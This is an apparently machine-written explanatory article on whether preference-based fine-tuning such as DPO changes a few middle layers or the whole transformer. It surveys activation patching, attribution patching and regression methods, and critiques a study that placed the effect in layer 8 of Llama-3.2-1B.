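# Do preference-based fine-tuning effects concentrate in a few middle layers or spread across the whole network?

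## Preference tuning, transformer layers and what "localised" can mean

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two or more responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and together with other kinds of fine-tuning it turns the pretrained model into a chat assistant. Its effect on behaviour is easy to observe, but researchers disagree about where in the network it occurs. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 16 in a small model and 96 in GPT-3. Preference tuning might alter what happens in a few layers near the middle or in all of them.

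If preference tuning changed only a handful of layers, it would allow practical shortcuts that a change across the whole network would not. An auditor could compare only those layers before and after tuning, a developer could repair or strengthen the learned behaviour by editing a small part of the network, and a monitoring tool could watch one stretch of layers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that engineers could also make training more efficient if updates were concentrated in a few layers.

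### Layers and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position, called the residual stream, as a running sum. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

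A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions: a head reads from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and writes into the stream of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of many simple units known as neurons, then works on each position separately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps for layer $l$ as

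$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{l-1})), \qquad z_l = z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_l)),$$

where $z_{l-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer, $z_l$ is the stream that leaves it, and Norm rescales the vector before each part reads it.

Changes are hard to locate mainly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. That output stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream after layer 10 holds the contributions of all ten layers. If two models differ at that point, the difference may come from any of the ten. Later layers also take what earlier layers wrote as input, so new weights in layer 3 can change what layer 10 computes even if layer 10's own weights don't change.

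Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing them requires a common scale, such as relative depth. This is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, counting the first layer as 1. Many papers start counting at 0, which shifts every label by one. In a 16-layer model with layers numbered 0 to 15, "layer 8" is the ninth layer and has a relative depth of 9/16, or 0.56. The matching layer in a 32-layer model is the eighteenth.

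### SFT, RLHF and DPO

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and the basis of instruction-following, while preference tuning mostly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, whereas preference tuning compares whole responses and so also shows the model what to avoid.

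The older form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the classic three-step method. The language model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A reward model then learns from human comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. This last step also penalises the language model for drifting from the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

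Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a closed form. In that solution the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share this last term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and a frozen copy of its starting point:

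$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, normally the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

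Most experiments on where preference tuning acts use a simpler quantity, the preference margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, given the same prompt. Suppose the SFT model assigns the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. The margin is −2, so the model favours the rejected response. After DPO the log-probabilities are −41 and −45, and the margin is +4. The expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss can be rearranged into $\beta$ times the increase in the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an increase of 6, the expression equals 0.6, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

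The margin can grow even when the preferred response becomes less likely. If DPO had moved the two log-probabilities to −44 and −50, the margin would be +6 and the loss lower still, at 0.37, but the preferred response would be about seven times less probable than at the start. This happens in practice, and Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse it as the "squeezing effect" in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. A layer with a large effect on the margin therefore separates the two responses, but it may not make the model write the better one.

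The DPO loss does not favour any layer over another. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, the set of all trainable parameters, and the residual stream connects every layer to the output, so the error signal reaches every layer. A developer can freeze some layers, but the objective does not require it. Layers can still change by different amounts, because gradients differ in size and successive updates can cancel. Experimenters therefore have to measure a trained model to find out whether the effect concentrates in a few layers.

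The choice of models to compare matters as much as the measurement. A model pair is two checkpoints (saved versions) with the same architecture, one from before the training under study and one from after. Published pairs often span several training stages. According to the Llama 3.2 model information hosted by NVIDIA, Meta's post-training ran through several rounds, each with SFT, rejection sampling (generating many responses and keeping the best for further training) and DPO. Comparing the base model with the Instruct model therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps. To isolate preference tuning, researchers need a pair such as the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the Tülu 3 model family, both of which its developers released.

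### Five claims under one word

Papers that call a change "localised" may be making any of five claims about a layer.

1. The weights changed most here. A researcher subtracts the untuned weights from the tuned ones and compares the differences layer by layer. This requires no text at all, and for the same reason it gives no information about which differences affect the output.
2. The activations differ most here. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, the residual stream among them. The researcher runs both models on the same text and compares these numbers. Since the stream accumulates, a large difference at one layer may have built up over many earlier ones.
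3. A probe can read the preference off here. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from the activations at one layer. Success shows that the information is present, though the model may make no use of it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a stark case outside preferences: probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well in six open-weight models, while the models' own answers failed to separate them and often ranked them the wrong way round.
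4. Moving this layer transfers the behaviour. The researcher copies something from the tuned model into the untuned one and checks whether the behaviour comes along. In cross-model patching the copied item is a set of activations. In weight transplantation it is a set of weights; *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes hybrids of this kind, built at scales from every attention layer in the network down to blocks of four MLP layers.
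5. Training this layer alone is enough. The researcher freezes the rest of the network, runs preference tuning on one layer or a few, and compares the result with full tuning. A good result shows that those layers can carry the change. Ordinary training may still put it elsewhere, and other layers might have served equally well.

Different methods can locate the same tuning effect in different layers. Suppose tuning changes only layer 3 of a sixteen-layer model, so that it now adds a signal to the residual stream whenever a request is harmful. Layer 10 could already turn such a signal into a refusal. Comparing weights before and after tuning shows a change only at layer 3. Yet if what layer 10 adds to the stream in the tuned model is copied into the untuned one, the untuned model refuses. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only one could place the mechanism in an early layer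 or a middle layer, depending on which it reported.

Real models show a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on simple formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in English capitals. They copied one component at a time into the base model and measured how much this restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. When they copied activations, attention heads in the middle layers scored highest. When they copied weights, the best scores shifted towards MLP neurons in the early layers, and the two rankings overlapped little. Further tests were consistent with the two groups playing different roles. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Laubrock reports a comparable split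 in two models with checkpoints from each training stage. The weights responsible for a change in authorship judgements were in the early layers, but activations at the positions after the text transferred the change from the middle layers onward.

Neither study isolates preference tuning. The Llama pairs differ by instruction tuning as a whole, and Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgements to SFT. The studies do show that the question of where an effect is located can have two correct answers in the same network, even when both methods involve transferring something.

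### A narrow band, a spread, or unequal shares

The case for a narrow middle band rests on patching. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and concludes that a single middle layer dominates. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis makes such a result plausible. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Such a modest adjustment could fit in a small part of the network, but it could equally well consist of slight shifts throughout, so the hypothesis is consistent with a narrow band but doesn't predict one.

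The clearest evidence for the opposing view, that the change runs through the full depth of the network, comes from weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the parameters had stayed the same to within a small tolerance. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In the two models they broke down by layer, one trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, nearly every layer had a similar share of altered parameters; only the normalisation weights barely changed. They infer that recovering the tuned behaviour requires updates in all layers. The counts alone do not support that inference, because they treat tiny and large changes alike and do not measure their effect on the output.

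A single model could show both patterns, because one result concerns which activations shift the preference margin and the other concerns which weights changed.

An intermediate possibility is that many layers contribute, but by very different amounts and not all in the same direction. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that switched off attention layers in SFT and DPO versions of Llama-3-8B on 300 question-answering inputs and measured how each removal changed the margin between a target token and a competing one. Between the two versions, a layer's effect changed by an average of 1.00 margin units in absolute value, and eight of the 32 layers switched between helping and hindering the target. Eleven layers still hindered the target on average after DPO. The test leaves out the MLPs and scores one token, whereas the preference margin scores a whole response. Within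 those limits, the results fit neither a single decisive layer nor an even spread.

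## How swapping activations between two models measures a layer's contribution

Researchers first used activation patching to study a single model on two inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". On the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

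Cross-model patching runs the same text through two models and copies activations from one into the other. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at keeping track of objects. Their test prompts described the contents of seven boxes and asked about one of them, and accuracy rose from 66 to 82 per cent after fine-tuning. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying only the group of heads that retrieves the object from the correct place in the text raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. Because the models were tuned on arithmetic, the result is not evidence about where preference tuning acts. It does show that an untuned model can use activations from its tuned descendant. This was not certain in advance,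 because fine-tuning could have led the two models to encode the same information in different directions or at different scales.

### The procedure

To measure what layer $k$ contributes to a preference effect, a researcher needs a pair of models and a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

1. Run the untuned model on the prompt followed by the preferred response, and on the prompt followed by the rejected one. The two log-probabilities give its preference margin, $M_U$.
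2. Run the tuned model on the same two texts. Store its activations at layer $k$ and compute its margin, $M_T$.
3. Run the untuned model on both texts again. When it reaches layer $k$, replace its activations with those the tuned model produced on the same text.
4. Let the remaining layers of the untuned model compute from the replaced values, and calculate the margin of this hybrid, $M_k$.
5. Subtract to get the effect, $E_k = M_k - M_U$. Average it over all the prompts and repeat the procedure for every layer.

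If the untuned model has a margin of −2, the tuned model has a margin of +4, and the hybrid for layer 8 has a margin of +1, the layer's effect is 3, or half the gap between the models. Dividing by the gap makes different model pairs comparable, but small gaps can inflate the result. On a prompt where the gap is 0.1, an effect of 1 is 1,000 per cent of the gap, so it is safer to average effects and gaps separately across prompts before dividing.

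Chaudhury measured the effect of each patch between the two Llama-3.2-1B models as the change in this margin. The hybrid only scores existing responses, so the effect doesn't show what it would write.

### Which activations to replace

A full-stream patch overwrites the whole residual stream after layer $k$. Suppose it does so at every token position. The untuned model's first $k$ layers have already run by then, but the patch discards everything they computed, and the layers above receive only the tuned stream. If $T_l$ and $U_l$ stand for layer $l$ of the tuned and untuned models, and $L$ is the number of layers, the hybrid computes

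$$U_L \circ \cdots \circ U_{k+1} \circ T_k \circ \cdots \circ T_1 .$$

The resulting network has tuned layers up to $k$ and untuned layers above. Laubrock points out that this is the same operation as model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another.

The patch's effect is cumulative because each step up the network adds a tuned layer to the hybrid. At $k = L$ every layer is tuned, and only the final normalisation and the output matrix, which turn the last stream into token probabilities, still come from the untuned model. The effect at the last layer must therefore equal the whole gap between the models, apart from the difference those two components make. Laubrock checked both ends of the range on the authorship and truth tasks. In 15 of 16 cases the hybrid came within 0.05 of the matching intact checkpoint on d′, a measure of how well the answers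 separate two classes, and the largest difference was 0.12.

A published curve that peaks in the middle layers and falls back to zero at the last one cannot come from full-stream patches at every position, unless the final normalisation and output matrix account for nearly all of the gap. Estimating a single layer's contribution from a full-stream curve requires subtracting neighbouring points. The difference $E_k - E_{k-1}$ is the gain from tuning layer $k$ when every layer below it is tuned and every layer above it is not.

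A component patch replaces only what one layer, attention head or MLP adds to the stream. For a whole layer, the stream after the patch is

$$z^{U}_{k-1} + a^{T}_{k}, \qquad a^{T}_{k} = z^{T}_{k} - z^{T}_{k-1},$$

where $z^{U}_{k-1}$ is the untuned stream that enters the layer and $a^{T}_{k}$ is what layer $k$ added in the tuned model. The contributions of the untuned layers below stay in place. The layers above recompute, so the measured effect includes their reaction to the new input. The copied addition still reflects the earlier tuned layers, whose output layer $k$ read.

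Some researchers set a component's output to zero instead of replacing it with the untuned model's output. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* uses both methods. Zeroing removes everything the component does, including what it learned in pretraining, while replacement removes only the difference that tuning made.

### Which positions to patch

A patch can also cover only some token positions. Laubrock separately patched the text under judgement, the question after it and the final position to find where in the prompt a change in the model's answers arose. The layers above such a patch still attend to untuned activations at the other positions, so the hybrid is not equivalent to a simple stack of tuned and untuned layers. Patching the last layer this way may not reproduce the full difference between the two models.

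With the preference margin, "the last position" can mean the last token of the response or the last token of the prompt. A language model predicts each token from the residual stream at the position before it, so no token in a finished response depends on the stream at the response's last token, and patching there cannot change the margin. Patching the last token of the prompt changes the probability of the first response token directly, and it changes the probabilities of later ones because their positions can attend to the patched stream. A patch after the final layer affects only the first response token, because no attention layers remain to carry the change to later positions. A curve for this position can therefore decline in the late layers even if those layers matter a great deal for the response as a whole.

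### A four-layer example

Researchers can copy activations from the tuned model into the untuned one to test whether they are sufficient to produce the preference, or copy untuned activations into the tuned model to test whether the tuned ones are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results.

Take two models with four layers each and the same final normalisation and output matrix. The untuned model has a margin of 0 and the tuned one a margin of 4. Tuning could have produced this gap in several ways:

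- Case A: each tuned layer adds 1 to the margin.
- Case B: tuned layer 2 adds 4, and tuning left the other layers unchanged.
- Case C: tuned layer 2 writes a signal that does nothing by itself. Tuned layer 4 reads the signal and adds 4, whereas untuned layer 4 cannot read it.
- Case D: tuned layers 2 and 3 each write the same signal. Layer 4, which tuning left unchanged, adds 4 if it finds at least one copy.

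Each cell below lists the results for layers 1 to 4 in order.

| Case | Effect of a full-stream patch, tuned into untuned | Effect of a component patch, tuned into untuned | Margin lost by a component patch, untuned into tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
| D | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |

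In case B, full-stream patches after layers 3 and 4 score 4 even though tuning did not change those layers. Treating every tall bar as an important layer would therefore identify three layers when there is only one. The full-stream results for B and D are also identical, so this kind of patch cannot distinguish a single decisive layer from two that duplicate each other.

Case C shows that a layer can be necessary without being sufficient. Copying layer 2's activations into the untuned model transfers none of the tuned model's advantage, yet the tuned model loses its entire advantage of 4 without layer 2. Copying layer 4's activations transfers all 4, but only because they already include the response to layer 2's signal. Copying one layer's weights instead avoids this effect. Tuned layer 2 then produces a signal that no untuned layer responds to, and tuned layer 4 receives no signal to respond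 to. Either layer alone therefore transfers 0, while swapping either one out of the tuned model loses 4.

The apparent location of the effect can depend on the direction of the patch. In case C, patching the full stream from the tuned model into the untuned one produces a curve that jumps at layer 4. Patching in the other direction gives losses of 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the jump comes at layer 2.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry with logic gates. Suppose a component produces the right output only when A and B are both intact. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't recover the output, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the output, and corrupting only one doesn't break it. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

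The effects of individual components also need not add up to the gap between the models. The losses in case C sum to 8 and the transfers in case D to 12, although the models differ by only 4. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* similarly cautions that its measurements show how each component affects the preference score, not what share of the score each component accounts for.

### Counting the layers involved

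Whether an effect is "concentrated" is easier to discuss with a number attached. One illustrative measure takes the component effects $e_1, \ldots, e_L$ and computes

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_k |e_k|\right)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2}.$$

If $n$ layers have effects of equal size and the rest have none, $N$ equals $n$. $N$ is 4 for case A and 1 for case B. Effects of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give about 2.7, since the largest effect is half of the total. Dividing $N$ by the number of layers makes it comparable between models of different depth.

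The measure works only on component effects. Applied to the full-stream results, it gives 3.3 for case A and 3 for case B, so it barely distinguishes an even spread from a single layer. It also depends on the direction of the patch. When the researcher patches tuned components in, case C counts as one layer and case D as three. When the researcher takes them out, case C counts as two layers and case D as one.

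Noise inflates $N$. If one layer in a 16-layer model has an effect of 4 and sampling error gives each of the others an apparent effect of 0.2, $N$ is almost 3, although only one layer matters. The formula also ignores signs, so two layers with effects of +2 and −2 count as two even though they cancel. $N$ is useful alongside the signed effects and their error bars, but it is a poor substitute for them.

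### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component on each text. This is manageable for a model's 16 or 32 layers, but a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer has 1,056 heads and MLPs, and far more neurons. Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs by estimating all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients during training.

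Let $a$ be a component's activation in the untuned model and $a'$ its activation in the tuned model on the same text. The exact effect on the margin $M$ is $M(a') - M(a)$. The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ gives the rate at which the margin changes as each number in $a$ changes. The method assumes that the margin keeps changing at this rate all the way from $a$ to $a'$.

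That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a researcher moves an activation a fraction $t$ of the way from its untuned to its tuned value, and the margin rises by $4t - 2t^2$. The slope at the start is 4, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 4, but fully replacing the activation raises the margin by only 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports errors of this kind for connections between components. Estimated and exact scores correlated weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

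*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder. One extra calculation with second derivatives gives the quadratic term. In the example above, that term is −2, and adding it to the estimate produces the exact answer.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the gradient estimate can miss a component entirely. First, an attention head may already place nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes then barely move it and the gradient is close to zero, although a full replacement could redirect it. Second, large positive and negative effects may almost cancel, so that a slight error in the gradient wipes out the total. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to fix the first problem, and dropping random parts of the backward pass to disrupt the cancellation in the second. It also recommends patching random subsets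 of the low-scoring components, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any effect the estimate missed.

Gradient estimates also have the problem in case C. In the untuned model, no layer can use layer 2's signal, so changing that signal does not affect the margin and the estimate for layer 2 is zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the compute needed for exact patching grows in proportion to both the number of components and the number of prompts, which makes gradient estimates attractive for neurons and heads. Models have far fewer layers, so compute does not justify omitting exact patches when making a claim about whole layers.

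### Baselines, metrics and joint effects

Patching results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers to find where the model recalls facts. When they added random noise to the name of a landmark in the prompt, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the landmark with a similar one, the peak almost disappeared. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states unlike those that occurred in training.

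Cross-model patching uses a checkpoint from before preference tuning as its baseline, instead of a corrupted prompt. The choice between a base and an SFT checkpoint therefore matters, much as the choice of corrupted prompt does in single-model patching.

The scoring rule can also hide components. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability failed to detect an attention head known to work against the correct answer. The corrupted prompt had already cut that answer's probability to 0.03, so it could hardly fall further. They recommend the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, which can move freely in both directions. The preference margin has the same advantage because it is a difference of logarithms. But it sums over every token of a response, so a few long responses can dominate the average.

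Zhang and Nanda also found that patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers at once gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. This may be because several layers carry out one computation together, or because a joint patch blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. A full-stream patch replaces all the layers up to $k$ together, so its effect may also come from a group of layers acting jointly rather than from any single layer.

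Removing a component has the opposite problem, because the rest of the network may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this in language models answering factual prompts, where another layer compensated after researchers disabled one attention layer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage such compensation. So if replacing a tuned component with its untuned version barely hurts the tuned model's performance, the tuned component may still have contributed, with another layer making up for its loss.

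### Illusions in subspace patches

Researchers sometimes patch only one or a few directions within an activation, to test whether a small subspace carries the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch changes an activation $b$ to

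$$b + \big(v \cdot a - v \cdot b\big)\,v,$$

where $a$ is the activation from the other run. Only the part of $b$ along $v$ changes.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the runs but has no effect on later layers. The second can alter the output but is zero in both runs. Let the two activations be $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$, and let the patch use the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of $a$ and $b$ onto $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$ to $b$ and produces $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now active, which changes the output, and a researcher could easily conclude that $v$ carries the behaviour. Replacing the whole activation would have copied $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged.

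Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in real models and expect it to be common inside MLP layers. The matrix that maps an MLP's neurons back to the residual stream sends many directions to zero, so activations can differ between runs along those directions without affecting the output. They consider patches to subspaces of the residual stream less prone to the problem. In one such case they found a single direction that the model really used, and they supported this with further experiments on its role in the computation. For preference tuning, the warning applies to any claim that a few directions reproduce the tuned behaviour. Patching whole layers does not create this illusion.

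### Hybrids that behave like neither model

A hybrid of the two models may do things that neither model does, or fail where both succeed. Its untuned upper layers never trained on activations from tuned lower layers, and the mismatch can damage the computation in ways unrelated to preferences. Laubrock notes that when a patch transfers more than 100 per cent of a difference, or less than 0 per cent, the hybrid lies outside the range of the two checkpoints. If the preference margin falls after a patch, the layer could carry an opposing effect, or the patch could have damaged the computation.

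Some checks can distinguish a layer's contribution from general damage caused by the swap. Laubrock compared how the two checkpoints arranged the same inputs in activation space, and measured how well each stitched model still predicted ordinary text. He also tested stitched models on a control task, judging statements of fact. The base and SFT models already agreed on this task, so poor results would have pointed to general damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control and testing on prompts not used to find the effect. It considers evidence for a mechanism strong when patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, and both results hold on new examples.

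### Whether a patching peak shows where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that carry a fact are the right ones to edit when changing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used patching to measure how much information about it each MLP layer carried. They then used ROME, which edits a single MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers.

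The two sets of results were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that patching had located there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. On average, ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last.

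Hase and colleagues patched with noise and windows of five layers, two of the choices that can sharpen a peak. The conclusion also held with other window sizes, a localisation method that sets activations to zero, a second dataset and a second model. Patching was most informative when they edited the model to give the right answer on a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles the patching experiment, but even then it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

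Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them, so an edit to another layer can override their contribution. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, in which a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction and so can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the model never stored the fact.

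The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and preferences may behave differently. They still show that locating an effect in a layer doesn't automatically make that layer the best one to train or edit. If patching located a preference effect in layer 9, that would be evidence about what layer 9 carries in the tuned model. It would take a separate experiment to test whether training or editing layer 9 works better than doing the same to layer 4.

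## The study that found one middle layer in Llama-3.2-1B

In a short paper from October 2025, Chaudhury, an independent researcher, gives the clearest statement of the localised view. He concludes that preference-based fine-tuning affects Llama-3.2-1B through a narrow band of middle layers, that one of these layers dominates, and that a few directions within the band account for nearly all of the effect. The paper's tables and appendix give reasons to doubt each conclusion.

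### The models, the data and the patches

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, which Chaudhury numbers from 0 to 15. He used the base version as the untuned model and the Instruct version as the tuned one. He tested them on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset in which Anthropic's annotators had marked the better response in each pair, judging some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness.

The paper describes the tuned model as DPO-tuned in the caption of its main patching chart, but attributes it to supervised fine-tuning in the methods section. Meta used both, in a recipe that NVIDIA's model information describes as similar to Llama 3.1's. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on synthetic data and responses selected by a reward model. It then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, mostly on new comparisons collected with the best models from the previous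 round. A patch from Instruct therefore carries the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The test pairs came from Anthropic's annotators, so they measure how well Meta's post-training matches those annotators' judgements.

For each pair, Chaudhury replaced one layer's hidden states in the base model with those from the Instruct model and recorded the change in the preference margin. He reports that the average gain came mostly from a few middle layers, with little from early or late layers. He singles out layer 8, just past the middle of the network.

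In the first of the appendix's three checks, Chaudhury patched activations in the opposite direction, from the base model into Instruct, and the margin hardly changed. He reads this as a one-way flow of alignment information from the tuned model into the base model. But if Instruct's preferences had to pass through a bottleneck in the middle layers, replacing those layers' activations with the base model's should have greatly reduced the margin. The small change fits better with a network in which other layers can supply the same signal, or with two models that had similar margins from the start.

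The second check used two controls. Patching the base model's activations into itself had almost no effect, which confirms that the code works but would be true of any model. Patching in Gaussian noise also had almost no effect, which is more informative because it suggests that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't favour the preferred response. How much this rules out depends on the size of the noise, which the paper does not report. Weak noise would leave the margin unchanged whatever explains the main result, while strong noise at every position should have badly degraded the base model's predictions and shifted the margins of individual pairs substantially, even if those shifts cancelled in the average.

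For the third, he mixed the two models' activations in varying proportions. The gain rose steadily as the share from Instruct increased, so the result is less likely to come from an abrupt failure that only complete replacement triggers. The steady rise does not identify what the activations carry, since any useful content in them would have a stronger effect at a higher share.

### LASSO and the coefficient for layer 8

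Chaudhury supported the patching result with a regression. For each pair of responses, he measured the distance between the two models' activations at the final token in each layer. He then used the 16 distances for each pair to predict the gain in the margin.

He fitted the regression with LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a method that tends to discard most of its predictors. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the documentation of the software library he used, gives the quantity that LASSO minimises as

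$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ contains the gains for the $n = 80$ pairs, $X$ contains the distances, with one column per layer, and $w$ contains the 16 coefficients. The first term is the squared error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by $\lambda$, so a layer keeps a non-zero coefficient only if that reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Chaudhury chose $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation. He fitted the regression on 64 pairs, tested it on the other 16, repeated this until every pair had been tested, and kept the value that predicted best. Fifteen layers received a coefficient of 0.00 and layer 8 received −0.18.

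LASSO can produce the same table when several neighbouring layers predict the gain about equally well, so the table doesn't show that only layer 8 matters. Suppose the distances at layers 8 and 9 are each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.98, their covariances with the gain are 1.00 and 0.98, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.5. LASSO gives layer 8 a coefficient of 1.00 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once layer 8 is in the model, the covariance left for layer 9 is 0.98 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, which is just below the penalty, so layer 9 gets a coefficient of exactly zero.

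If the two covariances were swapped, layer 9 would get 0.5 and layer 8 would get zero. This could easily happen by chance. If the gain has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two covariances would typically vary by about 0.04 from one sample of 80 pairs to another, twice the difference that decided the result.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for two equally good proxies for a hidden variable, each equal to it plus a little noise. LASSO tends to select either proxy with equal probability, and then selects a different, weaker predictor before the other proxy. scikit-learn warns users of the same behaviour and recommends elastic net, a related method that is likely to keep both. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that LASSO may also fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones it correlates with, so the predictor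 it selects may be irrelevant.

Distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be strongly correlated, because the residual stream after layer 9 is the stream after layer 8 plus what layer 9 adds. Chaudhury does not report these correlations. Repeating the regression on many random halves of the data and counting how often LASSO selects each layer would show how stable its choice is. Faletto and Bien also count how often it selects any member of a correlated group. If LASSO selected some layer between 7 and 10 in nearly every half, but rarely the same one, the data would support a middle region rather than a particular layer.

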